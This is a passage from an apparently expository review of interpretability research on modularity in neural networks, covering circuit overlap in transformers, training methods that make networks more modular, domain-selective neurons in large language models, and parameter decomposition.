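GPT2-Medium was right only 49.6 percent of the time on the colour task. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent when Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The higher accuracy isn't a fair measure of the model's ability, because the intervention supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The useful evidence is that the mover heads then attended less to those colours, as expected from the name circuit.

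Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model can't do this itself because information about the question arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. This is another case of a useful component at the wrong depth in the network.

Mondorf and colleagues found one-sided sharing between circuits in a 58-million-parameter transformer trained on ten string operations. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy it once, with 90 percent accuracy, but the circuit for copying couldn't repeat. Most pairs of circuits overlapped with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.20 to 0.30. Combining the circuits for repeating and reversing produced one that could echo the last symbol with 78 percent accuracy, although neither could do so alone. Other combinations worked less well. For example, combining the circuits for swapping and reversing gave only 33 percent accuracy on a shift operation.

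Larger language models reuse some of the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. They used attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of how much each neuron contributes to an answer, to find the top 1 percent of neurons for each format. The overlap score between digits and English words was 0.145, meaning the two sets shared about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would score about 0.005. The overlap score with digits was 0.078 for Spanish words and 0.069 for Italian words.

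Models that used more of the same neurons for problems in digits and in English words were more accurate on the English problems (r = 0.75). When a model barely used its digit neurons on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly reports a small core of neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems, along with neurons more specific to each format.

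### When overlap is not reuse

Two circuits may overlap because they share an algorithm or because every task needs the same parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to distinguish these explanations using six tasks and five language models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers), deleting a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit did. In one model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks.

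Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied widely between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9 percent of an example's circuit.

Li and Subramani's results weaken overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm. They count less against Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads, identified what those heads did, and changed some of them to test a prediction about the others.

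Researchers can also find evidence that a model reuses an internal representation without knowing which weights produce it. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, measured how a coding model's internal state changes when the requested function changes, using prompts for several programming languages. Adding that change to the state for a different language usually made the model write the new function in that language. They could also combine separately measured changes for function and language. They chose models that represent the task in a place where researchers can edit it, so the results may not hold for every model.

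In a toy version of the task, a transformer that could attend to only eight tokens at a time passed the combination test 99 percent of the time. One with unrestricted attention predicted its training data equally well but passed only 9 percent of the time. This second model kept little information about the task where the researchers intervened, so it may have reused something elsewhere.

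## Networks trained to be modular as a yardstick

Most of the networks described so far were not rewarded during training for keeping their parts separate, and their clusters had many connections to the rest of the network. In an ordinary pruned digit classifier, for example, 74 percent of an average cluster's connection weight leads out of the cluster. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how low it could go, since a working network might need that many cross-connections. Several groups have tested this by adding a pressure towards modularity while keeping the task the same.

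### A penalty and a head start

Filan and colleagues tried two treatments. The first adds a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, because a graph with low eigenvalues is easy to divide. Gradient descent can lower an eigenvalue λ just as it lowers an error. If f is the eigenvector, scaled so that Σ d_i f_i² = 1, then strengthening the edge between neurons i and j changes λ at the rate

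(f_i − f_j)² − λ(f_i² + f_j²).

This is negative when the eigenvector gives the two neurons the same number, and positive when their numbers are far enough apart. The penalty therefore strengthens edges inside groups and weakens edges between them.

The second treatment, clusterable initialization, changes only the starting weights. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6. About a tenth of the pairs share a tag, so the average weight size stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1).

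Computing eigenvalues was slow, so Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on small dense networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They later traced most of the delay to a coding problem. They tested the initialization on their standard dense networks. The table gives averages for MNIST.

| Network | Treatment | n-cut (trained / shuffled) | Weight leaving a cluster (trained / shuffled) | Below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
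|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unpruned | none | 10.02 / 10.04 | 84% / 84% | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Small, unpruned | penalty | 8.93 / 8.14 | 74% / 68% | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Small, pruned | none | 7.11 / 7.43 | 59% / 62% | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Small, pruned | penalty | 5.51 / 6.31 | 46% / 53% | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |
| Standard, unpruned | none | 10.02 / 10.17 | 84% / 85% | 5 of 5 | 98.0% |
| Standard, unpruned | initialization | 8.72 / 10.07 | 73% / 84% | 5 of 5 | 97.9% |
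| Standard, pruned | none | 8.88 / 9.18 | 74% / 77% | 5 of 5 | 98.4% |
| Standard, pruned | initialization | 5.75 / 9.20 | 48% / 77% | 5 of 5 | 98.3% |

In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.60, but it also lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies by 1.12, so much of the improvement came from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. The penalty also raised the error rate from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, which is more than the "little loss in accuracy" that Filan and colleagues describe.

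The initialization worked much better. It left the copies' n-cut almost unchanged, so the improvement came from how the weights were arranged. It also barely reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that ordinary dense networks are far less separable than they could be. A digit classifier can work with less than half of a cluster's weight leaving the cluster, but nothing in ordinary training favors such an arrangement. The tags were random, though, and we can't tell from the low n-cuts whether the resulting clusters had distinct functions.

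Convolutional networks responded much less. In small ones trained on MNIST, the initialization lowered the n-cut from 10.69 to 10.53 before pruning and from 10.46 to 10.15 after it, and no pruned network scored below all its copies. The larger VGG networks also failed this test, with and without pruning. But the architecture may not be the only reason for the difference, because the initialization was also weaker in the convolutional networks. Their same-tag weights started 3.5 times as large as the others, compared with 7.7 times in the dense networks.

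### Pressing language models into clusters

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) introduced an "enmeshment loss", a training term that discourages clusters from interacting. They found pretrained models "highly unclusterable" and reported that training with this loss produced smaller, disjoint circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes.

A longer study followed in February 2025. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured the share of a layer's squared weight that stays inside clusters:

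C = (Σ W_ij² over pairs in the same cluster) / (Σ W_ij² over all pairs).

Training then minimizes the usual error minus λC, where λ sets how strongly training favors a high C. The method divides each layer into equal blocks before training, because choosing the clusters with an algorithm gave no lasting advantage. If weights were spread evenly over k equal clusters, C would be 1/k.

They measured C in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, before and after two rounds of fine-tuning with the new term.

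| Clusters | Chance level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

With four or more clusters, the ordinary model and the one trained to be modular score near opposite ends of the scale. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition reached complete separation in every component and still solved its task.

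To measure circuit size, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that weren't needed for a given CIFAR-10 class. The remaining circuits had 61 percent more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. Some of this difference is nearly automatic, because the modular network's training loss includes a term that pushes weights between clusters towards zero, which leaves fewer weights for any circuit to use.

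The paper's first version presented evidence that the clusters specialized in different tasks, but the revision does not support this. The February version reported that single clusters handled particular image classes. It also tested GPT-2 Small with all but one of four clusters switched off. For about 30 percent of the examples in the ordinary model, no single cluster was enough, compared with about 1 percent in the modular model. But for many examples in the modular model, three of the four clusters were each enough alone, which looks more like duplication than specialization. The revised version of July 2025, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the modular models "do not exhibit more task specialization", although they do form smaller circuits.

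*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* retested the method on 100 ImageNet classes with four clusters. Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 57.7 percent. The study also measured how much an image's class reveals about which cluster responds most strongly. The ordinary network scored 0.036 and the clustered one 0.049, out of a maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Another treatment in the same study raised this score to 0.649, with an accuracy of 57.8 percent. It rewards the network when each image strongly excites one block of neurons and all blocks are used equally overall, and it sets all the other blocks in the layer to zero. This makes the layer work much like a mixture of experts, so the result shows what routing can achieve rather than what a dense network could.

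Even here, removal tests gave less clear results. Removing a block lowered accuracy more on the classes that mainly used it than on other classes. In the second fully connected layer, the difference was 11.0 percentage points in the routed network and 10.6 in the ordinary one. The routed network showed a clearly larger difference only in the third layer, at 18.2 points against 6.8.

### Clusterable and unclusterable at once

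Filan and colleagues called trained networks clusterable, while Golechha and colleagues called them highly unclusterable. The findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Filan and colleagues compared each network with shuffled copies of itself, and a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies even when most of its connection weight crosses cluster boundaries.

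C is an absolute measure, so it shows how separate the clusters are but not whether training produced them. It also squares the weights, which makes large ones count for more. In the earlier network of four neurons, with two edges of weight 4 inside the clusters and two edges of weight 1 between them, the clusters contain 80 percent of the absolute weight but 94 percent of the squared weight.

The same effect makes the treated language models look more separate than they would on Filan and colleagues' scale. With four equal clusters and C = 0.966, a typical weight inside a cluster is about nine times as large as one between clusters. But three quarters of all connections run between clusters, so if the two kinds of weight have similarly shaped distributions, about a quarter of the total absolute weight is still between clusters. That would be far less than the 75 percent expected by chance,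 but still enough to carry a lot of information between clusters.

### Mixed solutions to separate tasks

A classifier's clusters might be leaky because its task has no clean parts. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* removes this explanation with a task that divides perfectly. The network receives four independent numbers and has to output four, each a different function of one input:

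y = [f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), f₃(x₃), f₄(x₄)].

Four separate strands would be enough for the task, but a dense network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained without noise, learned connections that mixed the inputs. There are many more solutions of this kind, in which early layers mix the inputs and later layers undo the mixing.

The researchers then added random noise to each neuron during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation. Noise with constant variance (α = 0) left the networks mixed. Four clear clusters appeared when the noise grew with the activation, whether the variance was proportional to |h| (α = 1, called Poisson noise) or to h² (α = 2).

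With one hidden layer, the extra error that the noise causes is

σ² Σ W_ji² |h_i|^α,

where σ sets the noise strength and W_ji is the weight from hidden neuron i to output j. When α = 0, this is just an L2 penalty on the weights. An L2 penalty doesn't change when the hidden directions are rotated into one another, so mixing costs nothing. When α is larger, the penalty also depends on which neurons are active. Using this expression directly as a penalty, without any noise, also produced four clusters in deep ReLU networks.

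*Seeing is Believing* (2023) addresses a similar problem. The usual penalties stay the same when the neurons in a layer are rearranged, so they do not favor keeping related neurons together. The paper's method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space, penalizes long connections more than short ones, and swaps neurons during training to shorten their connections.

The noise results may also help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' dense networks more clusterable. Switching a neuron off with probability p adds a mean squared error of ph², so dropout acts like noise with α = 2. This explanation is compatible with Lange and colleagues' finding that dropout creates groups of near-copies.

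Modularity had two drawbacks in these experiments. In small networks, stronger noise gave clearer clusters but larger errors on the task. The noise-derived penalty also required much more data as the number of independent parts in the task grew. A network can learn that y₁ doesn't depend on x₂ only from examples that lie close together in every input dimension, and the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A realistic task may have many more than four parts, and nobody labels them in advance.

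### Functional tokens in a five-rule network

Shi and colleagues measured the gap in function rather than in connections. Their five-rule network receives two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and has separate outputs for the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b).

They call the subnetwork they extract for a rule its "functional token". A weight's importance for the rule is the average squared change in the rule's outputs when they silence that weight alone. They select the most important quarter of the weights in each layer's weight matrix, leaving out any with almost no effect.

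The modularity score M measures how far the importance of the selected weights is concentrated on single rules. For each weight, let p_r be the share of its importance that belongs to rule r, after adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs. The weight's concentration is

z = (Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

and M is the average of z over the weights, with more important weights counting for more. A weight that serves one rule scores 1, a weight that serves all five equally scores 0, and a weight that serves two equally scores 0.375.

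Without a sparsity penalty, the median M after training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three hidden-layer weight matrices, from first to last. With an L1 penalty of strength 5 (a coefficient of 1 in the training formula), the median in the last matrix rose to 0.883. A weight with 95 percent of its importance on one rule and 5 percent on another would score 0.88. Doubling the penalty brought no further gain. The first matrix stayed comparatively unspecialized at every penalty strength, so the rules continued to share early processing.

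Specialization should also be easiest in the last hidden matrix, because that matrix lies just before outputs that are already separate for each rule. M may overstate the specialization too, because if a weight falls just below the cutoff for a second rule, its importance for that rule counts as zero.

An L2 penalty of the same strength produced larger and less specialized tokens, in line with the noise study. But an L1 penalty had made Filan and colleagues' pruned digit classifiers less clusterable. The difference in tasks may partly explain this. On their polynomial task, which resembles the five rules more closely, the L1 penalty with pruning lowered the n-cut from 8.01 to 6.67, and all five networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy. It also raised the test error from 0.024 to 0.192.

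Shi and colleagues also tested whether tokens would still work when connected in new ways. Besides chaining addition and multiplication, described earlier, they built a(a + b) by a second route, as a² + ab. The squaring token computes a² and the multiplication token computes ab. They then round both results to bits and feed them to the addition token. At penalty strengths 5 and 10, both routes matched or beat the full network. Without a penalty, both routes still worked reasonably well, but the tokens were much larger.

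Recombination is a stronger test than keeping a token in place, because the token has to handle inputs that another token produced. But recombination doesn't show that the original network combines its parts this way, because each token is a masked copy of the whole network. A route therefore passes through the hidden layers twice, which the original network can't do in a single pass.

The accuracy figures also need careful reading. Shi and colleagues divide the share of correct bits by the full network's accuracy. The weakest full network in the recombination test got 78 percent of the bits right for a(a + b), so guessing at 50 percent would give a relative accuracy of 0.64. In a separate benchmark with shorter training, networks that learned all five rules together averaged 76 percent, compared with 87 percent for networks that learned one rule each.

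### How far the treatments reach

Tokens also appeared in a small transformer with two blocks and 32-dimensional activations, but Shi and colleagues leave larger models to future work. They chose the rules and gave each rule its own outputs, so they don't know whether the method would find parts that nobody had named.

The routing method has been applied to ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. But it divides only one to three layers, which its designers say is too few to claim that the whole network is modular.

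The largest models in these studies, Pythia-70m and GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters), are small by current standards. Golechha and colleagues trained both to be modular after ordinary pretraining. They divided only the MLP matrices into clusters, so information could still pass between clusters through the attention layers.

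## Neurons for language, formal, social and physical reasoning in large language models

Other researchers have examined whether different kinds of task rely on different neurons in far larger language models that were trained with no pressure towards modularity.

### Expert-like groups in earlier transformers

This work began partly as a way to save computation. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) noticed that a single input activates few of the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers. In a fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters, 90 percent of inputs activated less than 5 percent of these neurons. The researchers divided each layer into "experts", groups of 32 neurons that tended to be active together, and trained a small router to predict which experts an input would need. The models kept over 95 percent of their original performance while using 10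 to 30 percent of their MLP weights for each input.

Neurons can fire together without sharing a function, so Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 two-way classification problems, such as which of two meanings a word had or whether a stated fact was true. They studied T5 and Switch Transformer, a model built with experts. Neurons that did well on one problem tended to do well on others of the same type, and they were concentrated in certain experts. Disturbing the 3 percent of experts most relevant to a function reduced performance almost to chance, and did more harm than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons. The experts' functions had largely settled after about 15 percent of training, while those of individual neurons took about 75 percent.

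### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Neuroscientists have found that the human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning (such as mathematics, logic and code), social reasoning and physical reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models divide their neurons in the same way.

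They wrote minimal pairs for 46 tasks. Each pair has a prompt and an alternative that differs in one relevant detail that changes the correct answer. In one social task, Ali has just won a competition and the model has to say how Ali feels. In the alternative, Ali has just lost.

To find the neurons that matter for a task, one could replace each neuron's activation on the original prompt with its activation on the alternative and see how the answer changes. That would take a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one gradient calculation. The score of neuron i is

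attribution_i = (z_i^original − z_i^alternative) × ∂L/∂z_i,

where z_i is the neuron's activation and L is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative answer.

For example, the prompts "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" call for "are" and "is". Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and raising its activation by 1 would raise L by 0.4. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so swapping in its value from the second prompt should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.6. A neuron with the same activations but a gradient of 0 scores 0, because it detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb. A neuron with an activation of 3.0 on both prompts also scores 0, however much it influences the verb.

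Because of the last case, the method finds only neurons that carry the difference between two prompts and misses any that the model needs equally for both. The estimate also assumes that the effect of changing a neuron is linear. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* describes a version of the method for connections as often inaccurate, and improves it by calculating gradients at several points between the two inputs.

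### Forty-six tasks in six dense models

Han and colleagues studied six dense models: Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion), OLMo-2 (32 billion), Llama-3.1 (70 billion) and Mistral-Large (123 billion). Each layer has a single block of 27,648 to 32,768 MLP neurons, which processes every token without a router.

For each model, they kept the tasks on which it answered both prompts in a pair correctly at least 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They calculated attributions at the last token before the answer, summed them over each task's examples, and selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons. This gave 1,311 neurons per task in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

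They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which averaged 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. In Mistral-Small, for example, two tasks from the same domain shared about 260 of their 1,311 neurons, and two from different domains shared about 80. In every model, overlap was at least 3.5 times as high within domains as across them.

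The researchers then tested whether the selected neurons affect the model's answers. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the figures by domain.

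| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference between the two accuracy drops was not statistically significant.

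Formal reasoning also strongly influences the headline figures, because its 20 tasks supply about two thirds of all same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within domains would be 19 points. Eight of the formal tasks are also closely related, since they cover four kinds of arithmetic problem, each written once in symbols and once in words.

### Swapping activations or removing them

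Replacing activations with values from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, so it can do more damage than removing the neurons' information would. This method may also miss some dependence on neurons from other domains. If a grammar neuron responds identically to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, swapping its two values changes nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to read the problem.

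Han and colleagues checked their results in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by setting the neurons to their average activation or to zero. Each cell below gives the accuracy drop, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain, then the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons | Swapped | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
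| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The neurons remained selective under all three treatments, which is good evidence that the swap doesn't cause the differences between domains. But the effects were much smaller. When the model lost the information in its top neurons for one physical-reasoning task, its scores on other physical tasks fell by less than 4 points. Most of its physical-reasoning ability must come from other neurons, or other parts of the model can make up for the loss.

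In one illustration, the researchers zeroed a much larger set, the top 5 percent of neurons for a domain, and asked the model how heat changes a rubber band. With its language neurons zeroed, the model gave a physically correct answer that contained grammatical errors. Zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons instead left its sentences grammatical but its conclusions wrong.

### Could the wording explain the groups?

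Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so Han and colleagues tested whether similar wording might account for the overlap. When an algorithm sorted the 46 tasks into four groups by neuron overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. When they sorted the tasks by prompt similarity instead, the index was 0.39 with a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, 0.36 with word meanings, 0.12 with word counts and 0.04 with Qwen2.5's own input representations.

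They also tested whether sharing a domain still predicted overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the effect was much weaker with the sentence model (a standardized coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Wording therefore seems to explain some but not all of the grouping.

As a further control, the researchers tested GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model. It answered both prompts correctly in 77 percent of language pairs but in only 3 to 9 percent of pairs in the three reasoning domains. There it usually gave the same answer to both prompts, so it scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them. When the researchers left out the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. They conclude that the groups appear only when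 a model can do the tasks.

This conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2 is a weak comparison because it differs from the six main models in size and training as well as ability. It has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1 percent is about 37 neurons per task, which makes the overlaps noisy. The paper also describes GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than any large model's, but its standardized effect size was 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in the large models.

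### Overlap before any learning

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M and applied attribution patching at every step, starting with the random initial weights, to track the groups of neurons. They used 14 tasks modelled on those of Han and colleagues, covering language, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and selected the top 1 percent of neurons (983) for each task.

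Two tasks stood out because they already shared 15.3 percent of their top neurons before the first training step. Both test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these", one with regular plurals ("boys") and the other with irregular ones ("axes").

Two random sets of this size would share 1 percent, but Li and Li consider that baseline too low because related tasks tend to share some neurons in the early layers anyway. Their baseline is 4.2 percent, the average overlap one step into training between each of the two tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun. The overlap at the start was about 3.6 times this baseline.

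A network with random weights has learned nothing, so this overlap must come from the prompts, the architecture and the measurement. Perhaps both tasks make the same change, such as "this" to "these", and a random network responds to it with many of the same neurons. Li and Li don't know which feature of the prompts is responsible, and two of their tests gave conflicting evidence.

Learning then greatly increased the overlap. By step 85, the two tasks shared 53.6 percent of their top neurons, after sudden jumps around steps 19 and 80. Many neurons moved in and out of the shared set, and 165 belonged to it both shortly after the first jump and at the second.

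Converted to IoU, the starting overlap is about 8 percent. With the same cutoff of 1 percent, the trained models of Han and colleagues averaged 9.8 percent within domains and 4.7 percent across them. The 8 percent should not be subtracted from these averages, because it comes from a smaller model and from that model's most similar pair of tasks. But it is large enough that, when two tasks are near-duplicates, a high overlap in a trained model is weak evidence that training gave them a common mechanism.

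By contrast, the physical tasks overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks from other domains, and Pythia-410M had barely begun to learn them. The ratio of the two overlaps was typically about 1.02 and stayed between 0.8 and 1.25 in 81 of the first 85 steps. In the larger study, these tasks come from a set that uses a common prompt template, so similar prompts alone don't seem to produce a physical-reasoning group. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no overlap beyond chance in their random networks, although they averaged over hundreds of problems and used a measure without gradients.

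The GPT-2 control helps address this concern for the three reasoning domains, because the same prompts and procedure produced little grouping in a model that couldn't do the tasks. It doesn't help for language, since GPT-2 could do most of the language tasks and the strongest overlap before learning was between two of them. A better control would run the same 46 tasks on random-weight copies of the six large models, which Han and colleagues don't report doing.

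The two studies also disagree about why the groups form. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering. Li and Li reply that avoiding interference can't have produced groups that exist before learning. Their objection applies to the two grammar tasks, but they found no early group for physical reasoning, so interference could still explain groups that form later. Li and Li's evidence comes from two training runs of one model, which clearly learned only some of the language tasks.

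### Finding neurons by their activity

In an earlier study, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from brain scanning. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the units that responded most differently to the two. They took these units from the outputs of whole transformer blocks rather than from inside the MLP layers. In all ten models they tested this way, zeroing the top 1 percent of units severely damaged performance on language tests, while zeroing random units had little effect.

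The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. To find units for demanding reasoning, the researchers compared hard sums with easy ones. To find units for social reasoning, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units caused the expected damage in only three models for demanding reasoning and four for social reasoning.

A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters and reported more negative results. Removing the most responsive units was not significantly more harmful than removing random ones. On three tests of social reasoning, removing the units selected for mathematics did more damage than removing those selected for social reasoning.

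These results show that strong activity is a poor guide to function. They don't contradict the findings from attribution patching, which also accounts for a neuron's effect on the answer. As noted earlier, the damage behind the apparent success with language may come from removing units with unusually large activations. Such activations can be 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even rounding them can ruin a model's performance.

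The two kinds of "language neuron" also differ in how much they affect other tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so fails at every task posed in words. The language neurons of Han and colleagues hardly affect other domains. A likely reason is that minimal pairs isolate a particular choice, such as singular or plural, whereas comparing sentences with lists of invented words picks up much of what a model needs to process any text.

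### Circuits that can do the task alone

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* used a stricter test, looking for circuits that could perform a task even when the rest of the model carried information from a different input. It compared five tasks about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, with five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking objects in boxes. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each circuit had to recover at least 85 percent of the full model's performance.

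The circuits showed little sign of a common language region. The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about form, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between tasks of different types. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks.

Testing each circuit on other tasks showed a clearer division between formal and functional tasks. A formal task's circuit recovered a median of 11 percent of the performance on another formal task, and a functional task's circuit recovered a median of 14 percent on another functional task. Across the two types, the medians were only 1 and 5 percent. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated the two types, but even within a type, one task's circuit usually performed poorly on another task.

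Han and colleagues point out that the functional category mixes several kinds of reasoning, which may explain the low overlap within it but not the low overlap among the tasks about form. The size of the circuits may matter more, because a circuit that works alone has to include general components as well as the neurons that distinguish one answer from another. When Han and colleagues built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, they needed about a quarter of the model.

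### How modular is the result?

An IoU of 12.9 percent means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23 percent of their top neurons. Two tasks from different domains share only about 6 percent, but two random sets would share 0.1 percent, so the domains are far from independent.

The separation also weakens when more neurons are included. The most influential neurons are fairly selective, but the many weaker contributors are much less so. With the top 5 percent instead of the top 0.1 percent, overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them, a ratio of only 1.4. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains part of the change. But in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, swapping the activations of the top 5 percent of neurons also lowered accuracy in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 43.0 points in the same domain.

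Han and colleagues didn't test whether a domain's neurons can do its tasks alone, or measure how strongly those neurons connect to the rest of the network. The reasoning domains draw on neurons in the same middle and late layers. The analysis leaves out attention heads, and researchers dispute whether individual neurons are the right unit. "Domain-selective neurons" is therefore a safer description than "modules". Monitoring such neurons wouldn't confine the computation they take part in.

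Han and colleagues also started from known categories. They chose the four domains from neuroscience, wrote or adapted tasks for each, and set the clustering algorithm to form four groups. The algorithm recovered the domains without being given their labels, but it could only group the tasks it received. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in human brains, so the expected grouping is itself partly a hypothesis. None of the 46 tasks was designed to reveal a learned search, and finding one with this method would require pairs of prompts whose answers depend on that search.

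## Decomposing a language model's parameters instead of its neurons

Grouping neurons can only reveal structure that lines up with neurons, and under superposition, a computation may not line up with any of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, cite evidence that computations can also spread across several attention heads or layers. So when researchers find no clean clusters, the network may not be modular, or they may have chosen the wrong unit to group.

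Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simpler sets of weights, instead of using neurons, heads or layers as the units. Each set can involve many neurons. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

### Two computations in the same four weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and the weight matrix W, written here row by row:

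W = [4, 2; 4, −2] = [3, 3; 1, 1] + [1, −1; 3, −3].

Both matrices on the right have rank one, so each reads a single direction of the input and writes a single direction of the output. The first reads the sum of the two inputs and writes along (3, 1). The second reads their difference and writes along (1, 3).

Now suppose the layer only receives (1, 1) or (1, −1). For (1, 1), W outputs (6, 2), all of it from the first part, because the difference between the input's two numbers is zero. For (1, −1), W outputs (2, 6), all of it from the second part. Removing the second part therefore has no effect on the output for (1, 1) but changes the output for (1, −1) to (0, 0).

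Deleting neurons or single weights could not show that the two computations are perfectly separable, because every weight in W is used for both inputs. For example, setting the top-left weight to zero changes the first output from 6 to 2 on one input and from 2 to −2 on the other.

### Four requirements

Any matrix can be split into rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing among them. Braun and colleagues base their criterion on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of data is the shortest one. A list of every neuron's weights describes a network exactly but is very long. A description of one prediction would be shorter if it included only the few parts that the network used for it.

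Bushnaq and colleagues call each rank-one matrix a subcomponent and train the subcomponents to meet four requirements.

1. Together they add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each is simple.

A helper network, trained at the same time, reads the model's activations and predicts how much each subcomponent matters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Call this prediction g, a number from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by

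m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, it may keep any fraction of its strength, including none. Training penalizes high values of g and also penalizes changes in the model's predictions, so g should stay high only where the model really needs the subcomponent.

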